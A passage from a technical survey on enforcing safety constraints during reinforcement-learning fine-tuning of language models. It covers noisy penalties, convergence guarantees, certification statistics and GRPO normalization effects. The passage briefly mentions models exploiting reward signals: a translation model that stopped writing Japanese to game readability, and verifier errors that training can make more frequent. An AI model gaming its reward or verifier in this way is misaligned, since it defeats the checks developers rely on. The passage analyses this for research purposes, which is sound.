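where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\varphi$ its density. With $\sigma$ held constant, the slope of this expression in $u$ is $\Phi(u/\sigma)$, the probability that a batch shows a violation of the limit. The exact hinge has a slope that jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold. Noise turns the jump into a gradual rise that passes through one half at the threshold.

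This changes where training settles. Suppose one batch decides whether the penalty is on, and an independent batch supplies the gradient of the cost. The average push against violations is then $\lambda\,\Phi(u/\sigma)$ per unit of cost. The reward pushes the other way with a strength equal to the true multiplier $\lambda^*$, if the multiplier is roughly constant near the limit. The two balance where

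$$\lambda\,\Phi(u/\sigma) = \lambda^*.$$

The table solves this equation for the 5% limit, with the standard error held at 1.36 points.

| Coefficient ÷ multiplier | Share of batches with the penalty on | Violation rate at balance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 91% | 6.8% |
| 1.5 | 67% | 5.6% |
| 2 | 50% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 25% | 4.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 3.3% |

Every coefficient in the table would hold the rate at the 5% limit if the measurements were exact. Because they are noisy, any coefficient below twice the multiplier leaves the rate above the limit, and a larger one makes the rate lower than the limit requires. These deviations are proportional to the standard error, so a batch 100 times larger would make them ten times smaller.

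Using the same batch to decide whether the penalty applies and to compute its gradient strengthens the penalty somewhat, because the batches that switch it on contain unusually many violations. For a policy whose only parameter is its violation rate, the penalty is about a fifth stronger at the limit, so a coefficient of about 1.6 times the multiplier is enough to hold the violation rate at 5%.

Bosák, Kliachkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Penalty-Barrier Method for Constrained Machine Learning*, find that the same upward bias can help the developer. They pass the measured excess through a smooth convex function and require the average result to be at most zero. The noise inflates that average, so any model that meets the transformed constraint also meets the original one. The inflation is at most the variance of a single cost divided by $2Bs$, where $B$ is the batch size and $s$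 is a scale that the algorithm adjusts. In the 5% example, this limit is 0.09 points for $s = 0.1$ and 0.93 points for $s = 0.01$.

This does not contradict the table. Their result concerns models that satisfy the transformed constraint, and a policy trained with a fixed-coefficient hinge may never satisfy it. Bosák and colleagues do not prove that their own algorithm reaches such a model either, and they construct a two-parameter network on which it and several competing methods fail to reach a feasible solution.

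Sampling is less of a problem when it only selects which constraint to check. *Hinge-Proximal Stochastic Gradient Methods for Convex Optimization with Functional Constraints* (2025) gives each constraint its own hinge. If the algorithm can evaluate each constraint exactly, a random selection of hinges gives an unbiased estimate of the whole penalty. The per-prompt limits of Hounie and colleagues can be evaluated exactly because they constrain the probability of a given refusal, which the model computes without sampling responses.

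### Algorithms with convergence rates

Optimization researchers have designed stochastic algorithms for hinge penalties on constraints that are averages. The algorithms are *single-loop*: they update the parameters directly at every step instead of solving a smaller optimization problem each time. They provably reach a point close to an *$\varepsilon$-KKT point*, where each constraint is exceeded by at most $\varepsilon$ and the gradients of the objective and the weighted constraints cancel to within $\varepsilon$. Such a point need not be a global optimum.

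Because a batch cannot reliably show whether the hinge should be on, *A SPIDER-type stochastic subgradient method for expectation-constrained nonconvex nonsmooth optimization* (Liu and Xu, 2025) replaces the switch with a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 as the excess goes from zero to a small width $\nu$. A small measurement error then changes the push slightly instead of turning it on or off. With exact measurements, training would settle at an excess of $\nu\lambda^*/\lambda$, a small violation within the theorem's tolerance.

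Their algorithm also periodically measures the constraint on a large batch. Between these measurements, it updates the estimate by evaluating the old and new parameters on the same samples, so that much of the noise cancels. To reach a tolerance of $\varepsilon$, it needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ sampled gradients and $\varepsilon^{-6}$ constraint evaluations, so halving the tolerance takes about 64 times as many constraint evaluations. *Adaptive directional decomposition methods for nonconvex constrained optimization* (2025) obtains the same two rates, up to logarithmic factors, for a different method that uses ordinary batches. Both methods need more samples to measure the constraint than to find a direction to move in.

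Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Single-loop Algorithms for Stochastic Non-convex Optimization with Weakly-Convex Constraints*, keep the kink in the hinge penalty and estimate each constraint with a running average, corrected for the latest change in the parameters. They note that putting the batch estimate directly into the hinge has no convergence guarantee for this class of problems. Their method takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-6}$ steps with batches of constant size, and the guarantee applies to the parameters at a randomly chosen step.

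The hinge coefficient can stay constant, but it must exceed $(L + \varepsilon)/\delta$. Here $L$ is the steepest slope of the objective, and $\delta$ is a lower bound on the slope of the penalty (before multiplying by the coefficient) at every point that breaks a constraint. The cosine problem fails this condition because its penalty is flat at $\pi/2$, where training can get stuck.

The single-weight model with violation probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ shows how conservative the formula can be. Suppose its reward is $0.6 + 0.4p$ and its limit is 1%. The cost flattens as $p$ approaches 1, so no finite coefficient satisfies the condition over all violating weights. Yang and colleagues suggest requiring the condition only near the limit, provided that training starts from a feasible model and takes small steps. For violation rates between 1% and 50%, the smallest slope of the cost is 0.0099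 and the steepest slope of the reward is 0.1, so the formula requires a coefficient above 10, even though the multiplier is only 0.4.

Liu and Xu instead require that, for every violating point within a certain range, some other point satisfies all the constraints by a margin that grows with the distance between the two points. Both theorems also assume *weak convexity*, which means that adding a large enough quadratic term makes each function convex.

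The theorems fit fine-tuning on stored examples better than reinforcement learning, because they assume that samples come from a distribution that does not depend on the parameters. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, so their distribution changes with the parameters. To compare old and new parameters on the same responses, the algorithm would have to reweight the responses, which adds more noise. Both papers tested their algorithms mainly on classification tasks, not on language models.

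These guarantees still allow violations during training. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) requires every policy the algorithm runs to stay within the limits, including the slightly altered policies it uses to estimate gradients. The algorithm adds the logarithm of the remaining slack to the objective, so the push away from a limit grows without bound as the slack shrinks. It uses an estimate of the slack that the true value probably exceeds, and chooses each step so that it cannot cross the limit if the estimates are right. It must start from a model known to satisfy the limits by a margin.

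The number of sampled responses is of order $\varepsilon^{-6} + k^3\varepsilon^{-5}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance and $k$ is the number of parameters. With only 1,000 parameters and a tolerance of 0.1, the second term is 100 million times the first, ignoring constants. Chen and colleagues emphasize, however, that the leading term, $\varepsilon^{-6}$, does not depend on $k$. In their experiments, which included a language model task, the method stayed within the limit with some slack throughout. The primal-dual method they compared it with crossed the limit repeatedly but came closer to the best reward.

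### When a batch contains no violations

At a violation rate of 0.1%, a batch of 512 responses contains no violations with probability $0.999^{512}$, or about 60%. The smallest nonzero rate such a batch can show is 1/512, or 0.195%.

A *fixed linear penalty* has no effect in the 60% of batches without violations, so the reward alone determines those updates. In the other 40%, the penalty pushes about 2.5 times as hard as its average over all batches. That average is still correct, but many training runs clip gradients to limit the size of each step, and clipping weakens rare large corrections more than the frequent small steps towards reward.

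A *fixed hinge* behaves the same way. With a limit of 0.1%, a single violation puts the measured rate over the limit, so the hinge is active whenever the batch contains one. When the batch contains none, the linear penalty has no gradient either. If the same batch determines whether the hinge is active and supplies the gradient, the two penalties produce identical updates. Any limit below 0.195% would give the same result, so the coefficient alone determines the final rate.

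An *adaptive multiplier* falls a little after each clean batch and rises after a batch with violations. With a limit of 0.1% and a step size of $\eta$ per percentage point, a clean batch lowers it by $0.1\eta$, one violation raises it by about $0.095\eta$, and two raise it by about $0.29\eta$. If the true rate is 0.1%, these changes average to zero. The threshold is still meaningful because the multiplier combines evidence from many batches.

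If the true violation rate doubles to 0.2%, the expected rise in the multiplier takes about 16 batches to reach twice its random variation. A larger $\eta$ makes the multiplier rise faster but amplifies the noise by the same factor. PI control adds more noise because it uses the difference between two successive measurements, which is noisier than either one alone.

The relative error of an estimated violation rate is roughly one over the square root of the number of violations observed. An estimate accurate to within 20% therefore needs about 25 violations. At a rate of 0.1%, that takes about 25,000 responses, or 49 batches of 512. The policy changes with each batch, so a simple average over all 49 estimates the violation rate of a mixture of old policies.

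Some methods measure a graded quantity so that they don't have to wait for violations. Entesari and Fazlyab replace the count of badly degraded safety examples with a ramp function that is never smaller than the count. With their main settings, the ramp equals ten times any increase in an example's loss, so an example contributes as soon as it gets worse. The constraint then requires the average increase, with improvements counted as zero, to be at most 0.005. This gives a much denser signal than a count, but it is considerably stricter than the 5% limit on violations that it replaces.

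Their guarantee that training stays feasible assumes exact values of the constraint and its gradient. For noisy batches, they suggest adding a buffer to the measured constraint. In the example with 256 responses and a 5% limit, a model at the limit would pass in only about one batch in 20 if the buffer were 2.2 percentage points. That buffer would use up almost half the allowance.

For a single prompt, a search can find harmful responses that sampling would rarely produce. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) builds a tree of possible continuations, repeatedly extends the most promising one and tracks each sequence's probability. The total probability of the harmful sequences found is a lower bound on the chance of a harmful response. If that total is 0.3%, the model breaks a 0.1% limit on that prompt. A total below the limit doesn't show that the model meets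 it, because the search may have missed other harmful responses.

### From training prompts to new prompts

A model can satisfy a constraint on its training prompts partly by adapting to those particular prompts. *AL-CoLe* (Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro, 2025) bounds the resulting violation on new data. If a model solves the constrained problem on $N$ training examples, its true average exceeds the limit by at most $\zeta(N, \delta)$, with high probability. Here $\zeta(N, \delta)$ is the largest gap between the training and true averages across all models that training could produce.

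The bound is useful only when $\zeta$ is small. For one model chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives a one-sided error of 2.2 points with 3,000 prompts and 95% confidence. A bound that holds for every possible model at once is far looser. A small adapter with 10 million parameters of 16 bits each has $2^{160{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, and applying Hoeffding's inequality to all of them would require more than 500 billion prompts to reduce $\zeta$ to one point. The actual gap is usually much smaller than the worst case, but the developer can't calculate it from the theorem.

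The same theorem bounds the loss in the objective, with main term $(2 + \Lambda)\,\zeta$, where $\Lambda$ is the sum of the multipliers. With a multiplier of 50 and a $\zeta$ of 0.01, that term is 0.52, more than half of a reward scale from 0 to 1. Tight limits can lead to large multipliers, which make the guarantee on reward almost meaningless even when the error in the constraint is small.

Earlier results, including *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, left an error that more data could not remove, because a network cannot represent every function. Boero and colleagues remove this error with the augmented Lagrangian, but they assume that the training problem is solved exactly, that the optimum is strict, and that some set of nearly feasible parameters with good objective values is bounded. Transformers violate the last two assumptions unless the developer removes the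 freedom to rescale weights without changing any output.

For ordinary RLHF without constraints, *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) proves that the loss in reward shrinks like one over the square root of the amount of data, if the data cover the relevant features.

### Certification on held-out prompts

Testing the finished model on prompts not used in training lets the developer bound the violation rate of that model alone, rather than the worst case over every possible model. Suppose the developer samples one response to each of 3,000 independent prompts and finds no violations. A model with violation rate $p$ would pass this test with probability $(1-p)^{3000}$, which falls to 5% at $p = 0.0998\%$. The developer can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 0.1%.

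The prompts must be independent. Ten responses to each of 300 prompts also make 3,000 responses, but if the model always fails on 0.1% of prompts and never on the others, a sample of 300 prompts contains none of the failing prompts 74% of the time.

A test this small also rejects many compliant models. Each test in the table has at most a 5% chance of passing a model whose violation rate is at the 0.1% limit.

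| Test prompts | Violations allowed | Pass rate at a true rate of 0.05% | Pass rate at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 22% | 74% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 44% | more than 99% |
| 30,000 | 20 | 92% | more than 99% |

A developer with only 3,000 test prompts therefore has to train to a rate far below the limit to be reasonably sure of passing.

Chittepu and colleagues build this into training. Their method is a *Seldonian* algorithm that releases a model only if it passes a held-out test. To make a pass more likely, training uses a pessimistic constraint, which requires the measured average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation to stay within the limit. With batches of 128 and a test set of 4,000 prompts, their formula would give a margin of about half a standard deviation.

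They ran the procedure 30 times on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, allowing a 10% chance of returning an unsafe model. All 30 candidates passed the test and were safe on a larger held-out set. With no failures in 30 trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 9.5%, just below the 10% allowed. In a second experiment with five cost limits, their method met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. That experiment had only one run per limit, so it is weak evidence about reliability.

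The choice of statistical test matters when violations are rare. Chittepu and colleagues use Student's t-test on graded costs, which is reasonable for large samples. With 0/1 costs and no observed violations, however, the sample standard deviation is zero, so the t-test's upper bound is also zero. A model with a true violation rate of 1% would pass the test on 100 prompts 37% of the time. They suggest Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative, which is valid for any bounded cost but would need about 1.5 million prompts without a violation to certify a rate of at most 0.1%. The binomial calculation above is exact for 0/1 costs and needs only 3,000.

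The guarantee limits how often the whole procedure releases an unsafe model, but the share of released models that are unsafe can be higher than that limit. If nine in ten candidates are unsafe, 5% of the unsafe ones pass, and every safe candidate passes, then about 31% of the released models are unsafe.

Reusing the test set weakens the guarantee further. If a developer tests 20 models that are all at the 0.1% limit, and their results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one shows no violations in 3,000 prompts. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, describe this as selection bias, because the candidate that looks safest is likely to be one whose measured risk is lower than its true risk. A simple correction divides the permitted 5% error among the 20 tests, which raises the requirement to about 6,000 prompts without a violation.

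Prinster and colleagues propose restricting an optimized model's responses instead of passing or failing the model. They start with a reference model known to be safe and cap how much more likely any response can be from the deployed system than from the reference. If no response becomes more than five times as likely, for example, the violation rate can be at most five times the reference's. Responses already collected from the safe model determine how loose the cap can be, and the system enforces it by rejecting some of the optimized model's responses, which takes extra computation. The method guarantees that the expected violation rate stays within the allowed limit, which is weaker than 95% confidence that a particular deployed system does. The guarantee also requires stable calibration, meaning that replacing one data point changes the result little.

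Larger samples do not correct a verifier's mistakes, and all of these tests depend on the test prompts resembling those in deployment. Suppose a model always fails on one kind of adversarial prompt and never on anything else. If such prompts make up 0.05% of the test distribution, the model meets a 0.1% limit on violations. If attackers then raise their share to 5% of real traffic, the violation rate rises to 5%, although the model and its certificate are unchanged.

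## How reward normalization changes the effective penalty

GRPO divides each group's centered rewards by their standard deviation, and this division can cancel a penalty's coefficient. Suppose a prompt has eight responses that earn the same reward, and one of them violates the constraint. Subtracting a penalty of $\lambda$ from that response leaves it $7\lambda/8$ below the group mean, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{7}\,\lambda/8$. The violator's advantage is therefore $-\sqrt{7}$, or about −2.65, for any positive $\lambda$, so penalties of 0.001 and 1,000 produce the same update.

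In a second group of eight responses, four are correct and earn 1, the other four earn 0, and one of the correct responses violates the constraint.

| Penalty | Correct, compliant | Incorrect, compliant | Correct, violating | Gap between correct and incorrect compliant answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 | 2.07 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.24 | −2.62 | 0.32 |
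| 100 | 0.395 | 0.365 | −2.65 | 0.03 |

Raising the penalty from 10 to 100 barely changes the violator's advantage. It mainly shrinks the gap between correct and incorrect compliant answers, so the group provides almost no training signal about correctness. Incorrect compliant answers also get a positive advantage, because the violator's penalty makes the group's mean reward negative.

If all eight responses in a group violate the constraint equally, subtracting the group's mean reward removes the penalty. The model can therefore learn about the constraint only from groups in which at least one response complies. For a prompt that the model answers unsafely 99% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight contain no safe response.

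Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, observed the cancellation in training, with a small bonus instead of a penalty. A 4-billion-parameter language model agent did household tasks in a text simulation. It received a reward of 10 for success and a small bonus at each step when its predictions of the next observation improved. In groups where every attempt failed, this bonus could supply most of the variation in reward. Bonus coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 all produced advantages of about 7 to 9, and each run ended with a success rate of 1% or less. Removing only the division by the standard deviation gave a success rate of 51.6%, compared with 49.5% for ordinary GRPO without the bonus.

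### The effective multiplier

Girgis and colleagues derive what happens to a multiplier when the algorithm mixes the reward and the cost before normalizing. Let $S = R - \lambda C$ be the mixed reward of a response, where $R$ and $C$ are now its individual reward and cost. Let $\sigma_R$, $\sigma_C$ and $\sigma_S$ be the standard deviations within the group, and let $Z_R$ and $Z_C$ be the reward and cost after separate normalization. Substituting $R - \bar R = \sigma_R Z_R$ and $C - \bar C = \sigma_C Z_C$ gives

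$$A = \frac{S - \bar S}{\sigma_S} = \frac{\sigma_R}{\sigma_S}\,Z_R \;-\; \frac{\lambda\,\sigma_C}{\sigma_S}\,Z_C.$$

The effective multiplier on the normalized cost is thus $\lambda\sigma_C/\sigma_S$. Since $\sigma_S$ grows with $\lambda$, the multiplier levels off. In the second group above, it is 1.05 at a penalty of 10 and 1.01 at a penalty of 100, while the weight on the normalized reward falls from 0.16 to 0.015.

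Within a single group, the ratio of the two weights is still what the Lagrangian prescribes, because normalization divides both parts by the same standard deviation. Adding up groups with different standard deviations distorts that ratio. Suppose one group in ten looks like the second group above and the other nine have four correct answers and no violations. The reward keeps its full weight in those nine groups, however large the penalty is. The weight on a violation is about 1.7 times the average weight on the reward at penalties of 3, 10 and 100. If meeting the limit requires a higher ratio, an adaptive multiplier will keep rising with little effect.

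The opposite error occurs when rewards rarely differ within a group. A violation then receives its full negative advantage even if the multiplier is close to zero, so training can push the violation rate far below the limit and lower task performance.

Both errors appear in the earlier two-answer example, where the violating answer's reward is 0.4 higher than the compliant one's and a linear penalty of 0.72 gives a violation rate of 1%. After group normalization, the coefficient determines only which answer scores higher. With groups of eight, any coefficient above 0.4 leads to a violation rate of about one in a trillion, and any below 0.4 leads to violations almost every time, so no fixed coefficient produces a rate of 1%.

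### Normalizing each signal separately

Constrained GRPO, the method of Girgis and colleagues, normalizes the reward and each cost separately, then combines them:

$$A = \lambda_R Z_R - \sum_k \lambda_k Z_{C_k}.$$

The weights are positive and add up to 1, so the coefficient of constraint $k$ relative to the reward is $\lambda_k/\lambda_R$. If every response in a group complies, the cost term is zero and the reward keeps its small weight $\lambda_R$ instead of being scaled back up. In the two-answer example, the violation rate again changes gradually with the coefficient, and a coefficient of about 1.12 gives a violation rate of 1%. *SafeDojo* (2026) later used the same separate normalization to train a robot policy.

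Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their fix does not preserve the original Lagrangian objective. It replaces the ratio $\lambda_k/\lambda_R$ with

$$\frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_R}\cdot\frac{\sigma_R}{\sigma_{C_k}},$$

which depends on how much the reward and cost vary within each group. For example, if half the answers are correct and 1% violate the constraint, the extra factor is about 5 in very large groups. In groups of eight it averages about 1.4, because most groups contain no violation and the others have a rate of at least one in eight.

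The factor also differs between prompts. In large groups, reducing the violation rate by one percentage point counts four times as much on a prompt with a 1% rate as on one with a 20% rate. Integrating the factor from 0 to a prompt's violation rate $p$ gives an effective penalty proportional to $\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of $p$. Four prompts with a 1% rate therefore receive about twice the total penalty of one prompt with a 4% rate and three with none, even though the average rate is the same. Normalizing each prompt separately can therefore favor models whose violations are concentrated on a few difficult prompts.

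The limit does not change, since the multiplier update still compares the unnormalized violation rate with the threshold. But the multiplier no longer equals the reward gained per unit increase in the threshold, so a developer can't apply the earlier bounds on the coefficient directly to $\lambda_k/\lambda_R$. Dividing by a small standard deviation also amplifies a verifier's occasional false alarms.

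### Other ways to combine rewards

In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) normalize each reward separately so that rewards that vary widely don't dominate the others. They prove that, when groups are large and rewards are uncorrelated, each reward's correlation with the advantage equals that reward's standard deviation divided by the total's. For two such rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. Separate normalization makes both 0.71.

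In one experiment, models were trained to translate English into readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. With ordinary GRPO, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. One of its English outputs had a readability score of 0.99. An AI judge preferred the GRPO model to the untrained model in 35.6% of comparisons, versus 68.8% for the model trained with MO-GRPO.

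MO-GRPO normalizes each reward separately, so changing a reward's scale has no effect. This is convenient when the scales are arbitrary, but it is a problem for a constraint, because multiplying the cost by ten before normalization does not change the penalty. The coefficient has to be applied after normalization, as it is in Constrained GRPO.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026) also applies weights after normalizing each reward, then normalizes the sum across the whole batch. For a group of two responses scored on two 0/1 rewards, ordinary GRPO gives the same advantages, −0.71 and 0.71, whether the total rewards are (0, 1) or (0, 2). Before the batch step, GDPO gives −1.41 and 1.41 for (0, 2), because one response is better on both rewards. The batch step divides all groups by the same number, so it does not shrink the reward more in groups with violations than in other groups.

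One experiment compared GDPO, GRPO, and GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation over five runs on a tool-calling task, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required format. A model with 1.5 billion parameters used the correct format 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. Without dividing by the standard deviation, GRPO produced the correct format 0% of the time, though its accuracy on the calls was similar. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, which may have contributed to this failure.

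Weights can have little effect for reasons other than cancellation. Liu and colleagues rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for correct mathematical answers and for staying within 4,000 tokens. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on competition problems by at most 1.3 percentage points with either method. The share clearly increased only when the weight was cut to 0.25. They attribute the weak effect of the smaller reductions to length being much easier to optimize than correctness. When they gave the length reward only to correct answers, changing the weight had a steadier effect.

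Removing the standard deviation while still subtracting the mean preserves the Lagrangian's trade-off between reward and cost, apart from a common factor. The developer must then choose suitable scales, which may explain why this approach performed poorly in the tool-calling task but well in Wang's. An adaptive multiplier can correct a poorly scaled penalty by rising until the model meets the limit. Liu and colleagues and Ichihara and colleagues did not test this because their comparisons used fixed weights.

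*Safety as a Budget* (2026) compares three ways of normalizing the reward in a vision-language model with a harm limit of 10%. When the algorithm normalized the mixed reward within each group, the multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, but harm on held-out data was 10.6%, compared with 8.0% without a limit. Subtracting only the mean reduced harm from 13.3% to 7.1%, and separate normalization reduced it from 8.0% to 5.0%. Each figure comes from one run, so the ranking of the two successful methods is uncertain.

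*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) keeps the mixed reward in the numerator but divides by a number based only on the correlations between the reward's components. Rescaling a component does not change its correlations, so the division does not cancel the developer's weights. In the second group of eight, the gap between correct and incorrect compliant answers would be about 0.9 at any positive penalty. On four coding benchmarks, the method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average pass rate to 51.5%, compared with 47.3% for GRPO and 48.9% for GDPO.

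However, the formula can produce enormous advantages when a constraint conflicts with the reward. If the violating responses in a group are exactly the ones with the higher reward, the correlation between the reward and the negative cost is −1, and the denominator shrinks to the tiny constant included to prevent division by zero. The two-answer example has this structure, and so may a request whose only helpful answer is unsafe.

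Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* for keeping the standard deviation, because dividing by it acts as an adaptive step size. A prompt's objective curves more sharply when its rewards vary more, and the division makes steps on such prompts smaller. Assuming, among other things, that gradients for different prompts are nearly independent, they prove that the division speeds up convergence on average. In their experiments, it helped at 1.5 billion parameters but made no statistically clear difference at 7 billion.

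They also propose sampling each prompt with probability proportional to its reward's standard deviation. On average, this offsets the effect of dividing by the standard deviation, so the combined update points in the direction of the original objective. In principle, this would also remove the distortion between groups when the reward includes a penalty, but their analysis and experiments cover only correctness rewards.

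Another option is to add a penalty after normalization. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) does this for a hybrid vehicle that must finish a trip with its battery near a target charge. It also sets a minimum for the denominator, so that nearly identical returns do not produce large advantages. The added penalty is not centered, so it remains even when every attempt in the group fails, but the updates become noisier. The method satisfied the constraint 75.4% of the time, compared with 27.4% for PPO with an adaptive multiplier. The paper tests these two changes only together with others, and only on this control task.

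### Constrained GRPO in a grid, in driving and in mathematics

Girgis and colleagues compared separate normalization with normalizing the mixed reward in three settings. The lava grid experiment used five random seeds and groups of eight. Lava covered 20% of the squares, and a second 1% limit applied to the agent's battery falling below 10%. The agent earned positive reward only by reaching the goal.

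Normalizing the mixed reward over-enforced both limits. Violation rates fell close to zero early in training and stayed there, even though the learned multipliers were small. In one test with fixed weights, a lava weight of 0.01 nearly eliminated lava visits. Because the rewards are so sparse, in many groups every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, so a violation can determine the advantages almost alone. With separate normalization, the agent used more of the permitted violations and reached the goal more often.

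In the driving benchmark, normalizing the mixed reward had the opposite effect. The route-planning model had 3 billion parameters and trained on groups of 16 routes. The main reward measured progress and comfort, and the constraints on collisions, driving direction, and staying in the drivable area each had a 99% target. The table gives drivable-area compliance on test scenes recorded from real driving. Before reinforcement learning, it was 0.789.

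| Weighting | Mixed reward normalized | Signals normalized separately |
|---|---|---|
| Equal fixed weights | 0.625 | 0.661 |
| Drivable-area weight 16 times the main reward's | 0.643 | 0.765 |
| Adaptive multipliers, target 0.99 | 0.887 | 0.928 |

With the mixed reward, weighting the drivable area 16 times as heavily as the main reward, rather than equally, raised compliance by less than two percentage points. With separate normalization, the same change raised it by more than ten points. This is fairly direct evidence that group normalization had weakened the coefficient's effect, although the other constraints' weights also changed.

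The training curves for the adaptive runs support this explanation. With the mixed reward, drivable-area compliance stayed below 0.99 throughout training, even as its multiplier approached the maximum of 1. Progress kept improving although its weight was close to zero. This is probably because all 16 routes in many groups complied or all 16 failed, so the routes differed mainly in progress, and normalization scaled that difference back to full size. If each route has a 1% chance of leaving the drivable area, about 85% of groups contain no violation.

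Separate normalization let the multipliers work during training, but the resulting model still missed all three targets on the test scenes. It scored 0.957 on collisions and narrowly missed the direction target at 0.989. PPO with adaptive multipliers, which the table omits, did better on collisions (0.986) and direction (0.994) but worse on the drivable area (0.891), and it made less progress along the route. PPO does not normalize within groups, but it needs a second network, which GRPO does not.

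The third setting was GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The main reward favored short answers, and the constraints required answers to be correct, properly formatted and integers. The correctness target was 75%, 90% or 95%, depending on model size. *PPO-Lagrangian* is PPO with adaptive multipliers, whereas GDPO used fixed weights.

| Parameters | Correctness target | PPO-Lagrangian | GDPO | Constrained, mixed reward normalized | Constrained, signals normalized separately |
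|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 75% | 60.4% | 62.9% | 64.0% | 71.2% |
| 3 billion | 90% | 64.2% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 80.2% |
| 7 billion | 95% | 89.1% | 76.8% | 73.1% | 88.7% |

Separate normalization gave more correct answers than the mixed reward at every model size. At 7 billion parameters, the model trained with separate normalization averaged 257 tokens per answer, while the one trained on the normalized mixed reward averaged 120. Normalizing the mixed reward had made answers shorter at the expense of correctness. At the same size, PPO-Lagrangian solved about five more of the 1,319 test problems than separate normalization did, but its answers averaged 328 tokens.

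None of the 12 models met its correctness target on the test problems. Girgis and colleagues report that the models met their targets in training, and describe the difference between training and test results as a small shift in performance. The models trained with separate normalization still fell short by 4 to 10 percentage points on the test problems, so normalization was not the only reason the models missed their targets.

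### Length penalties and collapse

Normalization may also contribute to a common failure in training models to reason more briefly, in which answers suddenly become too short and accuracy collapses. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* by training the reasoning model Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems for 1,200 steps, using groups of 16. In the main comparison, correct answers earned 1 plus up to 0.3 for brevity, and the weight of a length term on incorrect answers varied. Each row after the first is one run.

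| Weight on incorrect answers | Accuracy at the end | Average tokens | Collapse detected at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.8% | 5,553 | – |
| 0 | 84.4% | 2,255 | no collapse |
| 0 | 59.6% | 591 | step 600 |
| 0.01 | 65.8% | 901 | step 600 |
| 0.05 | 61.8% | 991 | step 800 |
| 0.10 | 66.2% | 1,453 | step 1,000 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that any continuous length penalty on incorrect answers makes training prone to collapse, because it collapsed even at a weight of 0.01. These five runs are weak evidence for that, since one of the two runs with a weight of zero collapsed just as early. If the weight had no effect and only one run survived, there would be a 40% chance that the surviving run had a weight of zero.

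Across all their reward designs, they count collapses in all eight cases with continuous length signals on incorrect answers, compared with one of the other six. This is stronger evidence, but the classification is questionable. GRPO-LEAD, one of the methods that collapsed, gives every incorrect answer a reward of −1 according to their formula, so length cannot affect that reward. Reclassifying it would change the counts to seven of seven and two of seven.

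Their explanation also contains an error. They argue that when all answers in a group are incorrect and nearly equal in length, the advantages grow without limit because the standard deviation approaches zero. But a normalized advantage in a group of $G$ responses cannot exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$ in absolute value, which is 3.87 for 16 responses. Their own calculation for two responses gives an absolute value of exactly 1, yet they then claim that the advantage diverges.

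The sensitivity of the advantages to small differences in reward grows without limit as the rewards get closer together. Under a length penalty, two incorrect answers of 1,000 and 2,000 tokens get advantages of 1 and −1, and so do answers of 1,000 and 1,001 tokens. The effect per token is therefore a thousand times larger in the second case. Implementations usually add a small constant to the denominator, which limits this sensitivity when the rewards are almost identical.

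It is also unclear whether the length term penalizes or rewards longer incorrect answers. Lee and colleagues' explanation requires that longer incorrect answers earn less. But the printed reward for incorrect answers is minus the weight times $(1 - \ell/L)$, where $\ell$ is the length and $L$ the maximum, so longer incorrect answers earn more. If the runs used this formula, the term favored longer incorrect answers and cannot have caused the collapse in the way they describe.

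The brevity bonus for correct answers is a plausible alternative cause, and it was present in all five runs. If the model solves a problem 99% of the time, about 85% of its groups of 16 answers contain only correct ones. When those answers also have the right format, their rewards differ only because of length, and normalization cancels the bonus's coefficient of 0.3. Easy problems then train the model towards shorter answers just as strongly even if the developer makes the bonus smaller.

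Lee and colleagues propose a method that removes the length term for incorrect answers, measures length against a moving budget and lowers the brevity coefficient when accuracy falls. The resulting model reached 88.4% accuracy with an average of 2,134 tokens. Lowering the coefficient can weaken the pressure toward brevity only in groups that mix correct answers with incorrect or badly formatted ones. When every answer in a group is correct, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the coefficient. To make the coefficient matter there, the developer would have to change the normalization, for example by removing the standard deviation or setting a minimum for it.

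## How verifier errors change the constraint that is enforced

Training keeps the violation rate reported by the verifier within the threshold, so the verifier's errors change the limit on the true rate. Random errors shift the limit by an amount the developer can calculate. Errors the model can learn to cause are more dangerous, because training makes them more frequent.

### The measured violation rate

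Let $p$ be the true violation rate. The verifier flags a share $s$ of the violations, its detection rate, and a share $a$ of the compliant responses, its false-alarm rate. The measured violation rate $m$ is then

$$m = s\,p + a\,(1-p) = a + (s-a)\,p.$$

If training holds the measured rate at the threshold $d$, the true rate is $(d-a)/(s-a)$. The table shows the true rate for a threshold of 5%.

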